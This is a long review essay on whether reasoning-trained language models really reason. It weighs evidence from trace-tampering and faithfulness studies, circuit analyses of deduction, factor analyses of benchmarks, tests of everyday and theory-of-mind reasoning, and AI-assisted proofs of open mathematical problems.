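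Rewording lowered accuracy most consistently, even though it kept the content. The reworded traces sounded more confident. Expressions of doubt such as "let me check" normally made up 15.3% of sentences, but only 7.6% after a rewording, and most models then stopped reasoning earlier. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery, but their direct test gives weaker support for this. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after an early change improved results by 20.5 points when the change had moved the model to an unrelated topic, but by about 3 points or less after the other changes.

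These results fit the view that reasoning models have learned a general habit of checking. But all nine models could already solve the problems, so a strong model may have started over from scratch or recalled the solution instead of checking. The effect of rewording also suggests that the habit is partly tied to the style of text the models learned to produce.

### Whether the answer depends on the trace

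*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a trace can be logically flawless and still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Comparing the trace with a correct solution therefore cannot show whether the model relied on the reasoning it wrote down. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, changing a step in the trace to see whether the answer changes. Unfaithful traces are a less serious problem for tests like ProofGrid, where the written proof is itself the answer.

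Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran such a test on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took problems that a model had solved, put an error into one step of its solution, and made it continue from there. Gemma-2-9B, which is not a reasoning model, carried the error through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its accuracy without inserted errors fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% and 57.9%. Gemma therefore seldom relied on its written steps for easy problems but often did for hard ones.

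Jia and Mu attribute almost all of this variation to difficulty rather than to the kind of error, but in their results the kind of error seems to matter too. On multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, changed numbers misled Gemma 64.5% of the time, while misleading remarks in words did so at most about 24%.

The one reasoning model in the study, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, followed errors less often. It is hard to tell whether it corrected or ignored them. For Gemma, an AI judge classed between 4% and 89% of recoveries as silently ignoring the error, depending on the judge's instructions.

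Some evidence comes from probes on DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activity. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes predicted the model's final answers to general-knowledge questions better than chance before it had begun to reason. On GPQA-Diamond's harder science questions, the probes' predictions improved only gradually as the model reasoned. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters often settled on an answer internally and then kept writing as if they were still working it out.

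*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls steps with almost no influence on the answer "decorative". Such steps made up 30% to 60% of the steps in the mathematics traces it examined, according to Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. A decorative step may still be a useful check, since checking a correct result doesn't change it.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025), from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find shortest paths. Replacing the correct traces in the training data with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not lower accuracy. This result may not hold for extensively pretrained models, since the content of the training examples did matter for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*.

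### How a network picks the right rule

Looking inside the network can show whether a model does anything like deduction before it writes its first word. *A Implies B* (2024) studied problems such as this one:

> A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?

After a few worked examples, a model asked about C should begin its proof with "A is true". To choose "A", it has to find the rule about C, identify the relevant facts, and pick the one that makes the rule apply. If the question is about E instead, the correct first word is "D".

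The researchers run the model on both questions and record the activity of its attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. Then they run the question about C again, but replace one head's activity with what they recorded from that head on the question about E. If this makes the model more likely to answer "D", that head carries information the model uses to choose its answer.

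In Gemma-2-9B, a few attention heads had a strong effect, and they fell into four groups. One finds the relevant rule, another carries information about it to the place where the answer begins, a third looks up the facts, and the last selects the answer. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B have similar groups. This looks much more like following a procedure than recalling a finished answer.

However, the procedure is not very reliable. Gemma-2-9B wrote correct proofs for about 83% of the problems with "or", and Mistral-7B for about 70%. Tiny three-layer networks trained only on this task were almost always right and would rank first by score, but their processing did not separate into such clear steps.

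*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) extended the method to multi-step written reasoning. Models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were least certain when choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another, or choosing a rule. About 3% of the attention heads controlled each of these decisions. Disabling these heads sharply reduced accuracy on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, but the models still wrote their reasoning in the required format. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect.

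This bears on the format explanation because layout and the choice of steps depend at least partly on different components, so training could in principle improve either one alone. To find out which one reasoning training improved, researchers would have to compare these heads in the same model before and after that training.

### Rules that work for any words

A mechanism for deduction should work whatever the premises are about. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for one in Llama3-70B, which is not a reasoning model. They gave it patterns of arbitrary words, such as "dog lamp dog, tree ink tree, cup road", and asked it for the next word. The pattern here is ABA, so the answer is "cup", but with an ABB pattern the answer would be "road". Llama got 95% right.

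The researchers separated a word from its role by comparing examples like "dog lamp dog" and "lamp dog dog". Both end in "dog", but it plays the role of A in the first and B in the second. Copying the activity of certain early heads from one problem into the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other pattern, so these heads must represent the role as well as the word. Heads in the middle layers then predict which role comes next, and later heads look up the word that fills it. Disabling any one of the three groups reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero.

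The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the early and middle heads kept some information about the particular words. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) found something similar for syllogisms. The models had a mechanism that did not depend on content, but heads that encode world knowledge seemed to interfere with it. This could help explain why everyday content affected older models' logic scores.

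In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern to see when such roles develop. They measured how often swapping the internal representation of A for that of B changed the answer to the one the other pattern would give. This happened 98% of the time when any word could play either role in training, but almost never when each word always played the same role, although those networks still scored nearly 100% on ordinary test problems.

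More varied training data made the swap work more often. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it worked 5% of the time after training on two rules and 95% after training on ten. This agrees with the finding that varied logic problems transfer best to mathematics. The swap may miss some general solutions, though. With larger vocabularies, networks could handle words in reversed roles even if each word had a fixed role in training.

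In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning model QwQ-32B on a disguised version of Blocks World, in which "pick up" might become "attack", for example, but the rules stay the same. The disguise lowered QwQ's accuracy from 96% to about 33%. As the model reasoned, its internal representations of the disguised actions became more similar across different disguises. Inserting representations from late in its reasoning near the start of new attempts raised accuracy from 33% to as much as 43%, so the representations helped the model solve the problems.

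When random strings replaced the names, QwQ identified the problem as Blocks World and solved it with a much shorter trace, which suggests that its training data included something similar. When QwQ's base model processed QwQ's traces, its representations changed in almost the same way as QwQ's. Reasoning training may therefore have added little to this mechanism beyond making the model write enough text for it to work.

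### Same answer, different representation

One might expect a model that ignores irrelevant differences in wording to represent equivalent problems alike. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, found the opposite for the order of rules, which has only a small effect on the accuracy of some later models. Tao gave 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters rules such as $F(3)=7$ and $G(7)=-2$, mixed with irrelevant ones, and asked for values such as $G(F(3))$. Each of 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orders. The measure of order sensitivity is roughly

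$$\frac{\text{variation between the average representations of different orders}}{\text{variation between problems presented in the same order}}.$$

Models with higher accuracy tended to represent the orders more distinctly. The rank correlation was 0.86 in the easiest setting, 0.73 with more irrelevant rules, and 0.62 with longer chains. The correlation for longer chains was no longer statistically significant once Tao controlled for model size.

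A model has to keep track of where each rule is to find it, as does a person looking up rules on a page, so sensitivity to order inside a network isn't a sign that it fails to reason. But the study doesn't show that distinct representations cause better answers. It also measured average accuracy over all orders, not whether a model gave the same answer to a problem every time.

Measurements of model internals can also pick up format. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) warns that probes that seem to distinguish types of reasoning may be detecting only the vocabulary and layout of the source datasets.

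### Retrieval or reasoning

Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models work but thinks they rely on "approximate retrieval" from their training data. He told Quanta that this is "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. On this view, the trace works like mumbling to jog one's memory, and its meaning hardly matters. His group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), adds that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the answer, so nothing pushes the trace to be valid. Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic also doubts that this training encourages faithful traces.

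Yang, Campbell and colleagues argue that their results are "strikingly at odds" with describing language models as approximate retrieval engines. No stored text could supply the answer to a pattern made of random words. But a defender of retrieval could reply that the model retrieves the pattern and fills in the new words. If retrieval can do that for any words, it is hard to distinguish from applying a rule, and the disagreement is partly about what "retrieval" means. The pattern task also takes only one step, while Kambhampati is mainly concerned with long traces.

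Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He says that the company's model "is reasoning like a human would", and that Apple's puzzle results came from a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have. As evidence, he pointed to the chain of thought that OpenAI released with a mathematical proof. Quanta notes that this was a rewritten summary prepared by two human experts with help from another OpenAI model.

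OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish their models' raw traces, so outsiders cannot repeat the tampering experiments on those models. Outsiders also cannot inspect the internals of these companies' strongest models. The tampering experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, Tao's used at most 8 billion, and the studies of deduction circuits at most 27 billion. Llama3-70B and DeepSeek-R1 are larger, but both are well behind the models of late 2026. Researchers have not replicated any of these findings on frontier models, where the mechanisms could be more reliable or different.

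Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants "the right answer for the right reason", because a model that is right for the wrong reason may fail where no one can check its answers. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, sets aside the question of what to call what models do and asks whether a system can "apply an algorithm reliably". A mechanism that works for any content is not enough to meet that standard. Gemma-2-9B has one for "or" but still gets about one proof in six wrong.

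## Other reasoning tests and proofs of open problems

If training made models better at reasoning in general, the models that lead on formal logic should also lead on other kinds of reasoning, including kinds that companies have little incentive to train on. Such comparisons need care because newer models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything.

### Inferring abilities from many scores

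Psychologists use latent factor models to explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities that no single test measures directly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies the method to language models. The basic equation is

$$x = Lf + e.$$

Here $x$ lists a model's test scores, $f$ gives its level of each ability, and $e$ is error specific to each test, such as the effect of confusing instructions. The loadings in $L$ show how strongly each test depends on each ability. In this invented example, scores and abilities are measured in standard deviations above the average model, and the errors are zero.

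| Test | Loading on deduction | Loading on recall | Model with deduction +2, recall 0 | Model with deduction 0, recall +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proofs | 0.9 | 0 | +1.8 | 0 |
| Logic grids | 0.8 | 0 | +1.6 | 0 |
| Science exam | 0.5 | 0.6 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| Trivia quiz | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | +1.8 |

Researchers see only the scores and have to estimate everything else from the correlations between tests. If deduction and recall are unrelated across models, proofs and logic grids correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while proofs and trivia do not correlate. Researchers would then be able to identify two abilities. But if companies with bigger budgets improve both, deduction and recall might correlate at, say, 0.7. Proofs and trivia would then correlate at 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.57, and researchers may infer one general ability when there are two.

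Kearns fitted such models to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. One factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. An earlier study of 591 models had found a similar factor and called it a general ability. Kearns argues that it is mostly a stand-in for model size, since larger models scored higher on it, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which the abilities depend on size:

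$$B' = L\,(w \log n) + E.$$

$B'$ holds all the models' scores, rescaled to allow for guessing and for slower gains near 100%. $n$ is the number of parameters, and $w$ is how strongly each ability grows with size. The three largest factors in this model explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, so no factor dominates.

The results don't quite support Kearns's explanation, though. A version with the rescaled scores but without size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling alone split the dominant factor. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of the same size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on others. A shared reasoning ability or better training data could cause this.

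Two of the 19 tasks are logic tests: Formal Fallacies, which involves judging whether an argument is valid, and Logical Deduction, which involves working out the order of objects. Neither has its own factor, and both load moderately on a factor that matters most for spotting sarcasm, recognizing humorous changes to names and judging causes. Kearns also describes a 2023 study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, in which tests of deduction fell under "comprehension" while mathematics fell under "reasoning". The sample was small and the fit poor, but in both studies deduction was not separate from understanding language.

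Scores on the other 18 tasks also predict logic scores well. Predictions based on them had 93% less error for Logical Deduction and 80% less for Formal Fallacies than predictions based on model size alone.

These results all come from models that answered without writing out any reasoning, because the leaderboard that supplied the scores took the option letter to which each model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Its creators closed the leaderboard in March 2025 because its tests no longer captured improvements in reasoning.

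There is less evidence since then. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared models from different periods on two mathematics tests, a programming test and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. One component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models separated "depth of search" from "breadth of recall". This is plausible, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models cannot confirm it.

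*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The sample is large enough for the method, but a single factor is easy to find when a sample mixes weak and strong models. Krakauer notes that early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything, which inflates every correlation.

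Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed 1,000 open models and found that the total MMLU score mainly reflects factual recall. A logic test that ranks models the same way MMLU does may therefore be measuring something other than reasoning.

### High marks in mathematics and few correct proofs

Some models' scores vary widely between tests. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME competition, slightly more than o3. But on one of ProofGrid's harder proof-writing tasks, it scored 6%, compared with 22% for o3.

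Arkoudas and Batzoglou interpret this using psychology's distinction between crystallized intelligence, which draws on learned facts and methods, and fluid intelligence, which deals with new problems. In their view, a model's large store of theorems and techniques helps it in competition mathematics, but ProofGrid's bare symbols give it little to recall.

Memory of published solutions can't fully explain reasoning models' success, because o4-mini also solved about 22% of a set of problems from FrontierMath, a collection of original and very hard mathematics problems, while teams of human mathematicians averaged about 19%. Knowing many theorems would still help with these problems, so this result doesn't refute Arkoudas and Batzoglou's interpretation.

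But the two tests differ in other ways too. OpenAI reported the 99.5% for o4-mini with a Python interpreter, which can calculate and run through cases. Arkoudas and Batzoglou deliberately chose tasks that code does not easily solve. AIME also checks only a final whole number, whereas a proof fails if any step is wrong. If a proof takes 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 94.5% of the time completes 6% of its proofs, and one that gets each step right 97.0% of the time completes 22%:

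$$0.945^{50} \approx 0.06 \qquad 0.970^{50} \approx 0.22$$

A small difference in reliability could therefore explain the gap between o4-mini and o3, but it wouldn't explain why o4-mini is so much less reliable on proofs than in competitions. Lack of practice with ProofGrid's notation, or with this kind of proof, seems at least as likely an explanation as a lack of fluid intelligence.

Near-perfect scores also hide differences between models. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6%, 91.5% and 91% on the MATH-500 competition problems, but 35%, 49% and 94% on ProofGrid's easy proof-writing task. *HyperLogic* reports the same problem with older natural-language reasoning tests. On five of the seven it examined, three frontier models scored within three points of one another. When scores are this close, agreement or disagreement between tests is weak evidence about which model reasons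 best.

### Where reasoning training helps most and least

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, estimated how much ordinary training a company would need to match the effect of reasoning training. It fitted a curve relating ordinary models' scores to the computing power spent on training them, and then calculated

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{\text{compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model}}{\text{compute used for the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart}}.$$

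The gain for o1 and GPT-4o was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Estimates for other tests and models mostly centred on 10, but those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1 to 100. Epoch AI calls the figures highly uncertain. They depend on how long a model may think and on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.

Epoch AI also compared reasoning and ordinary models across its whole collection of benchmarks. Reasoning models scored more than 5 points higher on most of the benchmarks, and only about 10% showed essentially no improvement. The gains were large in mathematics but very small in creative writing and on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken.

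One explanation is that a program can check answers in mathematics, which makes training easier. Epoch AI leans towards this explanation but gives a counterexample. On AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model known for good writing. Epoch AI also warns of selection bias, because benchmark designers prefer questions with clear answers, and reasoning models do best on those.

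The gains are broad, which is evidence against a purely narrow training effect. They are also largest in mathematics, which is roughly what a narrow effect would produce, but a general reasoner would also gain most there, because long reasoning helps most in mathematics. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence for either view.

Comparing released models leaves many differences uncontrolled. In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences. They had one teacher model, Qwen3-235B, answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate one set of answers or the other.

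A 3-billion-parameter student model trained on reasoning matched or came close to a 14-billion-parameter one trained on ordinary answers, on both mathematics and general tasks with open-ended answers. The benefit was smaller and less consistent on general multiple-choice questions. A language model judged the answers, so strict answer extraction is unlikely to explain the difference.

Boizard and colleagues trained some student models only on mathematics questions. Compared with training on ordinary answers to the same questions, training on worked reasoning improved general multiple-choice scores only in students with at least 7 billion parameters, and scores on open-ended general tasks only at 14 billion. Most of the experiments that trained models on logic alone used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, so they might have missed transfer that appears in larger ones. However, Boizard and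 colleagues used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning may transfer differently.

Reasoning data also takes more compute to train on because the answers are longer. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, compared students at equal compute on 18 benchmarks. Ordinary training was best or close to it in most cases, and reasoning data was worth the compute only on open-ended tasks for students with at least 7 billion parameters.

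*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a more difficult successor to BIG-Bench Hard, compared o3-mini at high effort with GPT-4o. The reasoning model's advantage was smallest, and sometimes negative, on common sense, humour, sarcasm and causation. Sarcasm and causal judgement are among the tasks that shared a factor with the logic tests in Kearns's data. If reasoning training had raised a single ability behind all these tasks, we would expect them to improve together. However, humour, common sense and causation also improved least between Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and the larger Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they may be hard to improve by any method.

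More recent models have made progress on at least one task that depends on informal judgement. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tested how well models forecast the results of research ideas, as measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Between the lowest and highest reasoning levels, $R^2$ rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It hardly changed for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. No proof or calculation can settle such forecasts in advance, so the results suggest that long reasoning can help outside mathematics, at least in the strongest models.

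More accurate models are not necessarily harder to distract. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring in each question. Average accuracy was 66.5% for the group of models most geared towards reasoning and 44.3% for the group least geared towards it. The red herrings lowered every group's accuracy by 11 to 14 points. Irrelevant rules also misled several reasoning models in formal logic, though they barely affected the best models.

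### Everyday and social reasoning

SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. In an invented example, someone turns a full cup of coffee upside down over a sink, climbs two flights of stairs and puts the cup on a desk, and the question is how much coffee is on the desk. The calculation is trivial, and the difficulty is in picturing what happens.

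SimpleBench gives a human baseline of 83.7%, and its creators originally said that ordinary people beat every model on the test. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the models with 76.4%. Claude Fable later reached 81.9%, and Tabbit reports 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. The creators have since crossed out the claim that people do better.

According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* entry, the baseline comes from only nine people, who answered some of the questions, so a three-point lead over them is not meaningful. The 45-point rise since o1-preview is meaningful, but it cannot come simply from adding a chain of thought, because o1-preview was already a reasoning model. It may reflect better reasoning training, better base models or practice with trick questions, and the scores do not show how much each contributed.

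Reasoning models have gained less on riddles. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), 19 reasoning models solved 19.25% of 201 Japanese riddles on average, and 16 other models solved 9.42%. GPT-5 scored within the human range on a subset of 120. Newer models also did better, so some of the difference between the groups may not come from reasoning training.

Such comparisons can be misleading. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) found that o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse at emotional support than related chat models, which suggested that reasoning training made models less warm. The paper withdrew that claim after 11 comparisons that switched thinking on and off within the same model showed no effect.

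Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In the classic Sally-Anne test, Sally puts an object in one place and leaves, Anne moves it, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested several reasoning models on tasks like this in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026).

Claude answered every Sally-Anne question correctly with thinking on or off, so thinking could not improve its score. The researchers also wrote 14 questions about altered versions of familiar tasks. Claude averaged 71% on them with thinking and 50% without. In one, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

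De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, but does not give them a new kind of social understanding. The Jake example supports this, since the same model recovered with no change to its training. Similarly, GPT-5.4's answers about lines of people became far more stable with long reasoning.

Claude failed four of the 14 questions completely, even with thinking. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, Lin moves it to a suitcase, and Adu returns. The flower is presumably in plain sight, so Adu would not search the chest. Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and gave the classic answer. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to an inability to visualize the scene. Familiarity with the original test seems just as likely a cause, because reasoning models also repeated memorized solutions to well-known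 puzzles after small changes had made the puzzles easy.

More reasoning effort does not reliably improve results on theory-of-mind tests. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that higher effort made no significant difference on two benchmarks, ToMBench and ToMATO, and that slow thinking could lower accuracy on more complex questions.

Invented languages make it harder for models to rely on familiar patterns. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen on descriptions of fictional languages, running Qwen with thinking on and off. The prompts contained no examples, and the correct outputs looked very unlike ordinary text. In one task, models had to write a story in a language built from letter pairs that are rare in English.

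A model might use these pairs just because it had seen them in the prompt, so Zimmerman and colleagues also showed models the pairs while asking for an ordinary English story. These pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical English story and 57% in its story in the invented language. For Qwen with thinking, the figures were 2% and 63%. Some models also produced exact translations into another language, in which the correct answers shared no characters with the prompt.

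Zimmerman and colleagues give convincing evidence that models can follow such rules, but they did not try to show that models do so consistently. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so a model can apply a new rule to new material without reasoning training. Reasoning training may instead have made models better at combining many such steps without a mistake, which is also where GPT-4o fell furthest behind on formal logic.

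### Proofs of open problems

A model cannot have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. In mathematics, a computer can also check whether the new solution is correct.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was among the most famous of these problems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

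This is formal deduction on a very large scale. Translating the problem into Lean is also less of a worry than usual, because the hypothesis is a short statement that mathematicians know well. People can check that the formal version means the right thing, and after that they do not have to trust the model about any of the 17 million lines.

However, the number of lines is a poor measure of how hard the reasoning was. Five days later, someone posted a version with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) confirmed both versions by computer, along with a proof of a more general hypothesis.

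Some explanations for high logic scores clearly cannot account for this result. Claude could not have copied a finished proof, because none existed, and lenient scoring played no part. Reasoning models that could only repeat familiar deductions should not have been able to produce it.

It is harder to settle how much of the reasoning was Claude's. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Choosing a promising approach may be the hardest part of such a problem, and a model taking a logic benchmark has no expert to do that for it. But mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years without success, so Claude's contribution must have been substantial.

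A finished proof also doesn't show the failed attempts that came before it. With a proof checker, a model can retry a step until an attempt passes. As with pass@32, repeated attempts raise the chance of success: a model that proves a given step only 10% of the time would prove it with 99.5% probability in 50 independent attempts. A model with a high error rate can therefore still produce a correct proof, given enough computing power. That ability is valuable, but it is different from reliability, which most logic benchmarks measure more directly because they allow one attempt and no checker.

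One famous success could also be an exception among many unannounced failures. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) addresses this best, by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and counting how many have been resolved. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Because the ranking depends on mentions rather than on who solved what, it also includes the 68 unresolved problems. The count doesn't show how many attempts each success took, or whether AI succeeded mainly because the problems suited its methods.

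Most of the solutions were not lucky counterexamples either. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

Companies have nevertheless trained reasoning models more heavily on mathematics than on any other subject. A model cannot have memorized the proof of a new theorem, but it may have had years' worth of practice with the techniques the proof uses. Human mathematicians also rely on such practice, so relying on it does not show that a model cannot reason. The question for formal logic is whether the skill carries over to problems without familiar theorems or techniques. Neither the Riemann proof nor djbinder's count includes a comparison with a model that had the same knowledge of mathematics but no reasoning training, so neither shows how much of the success came from that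 training.
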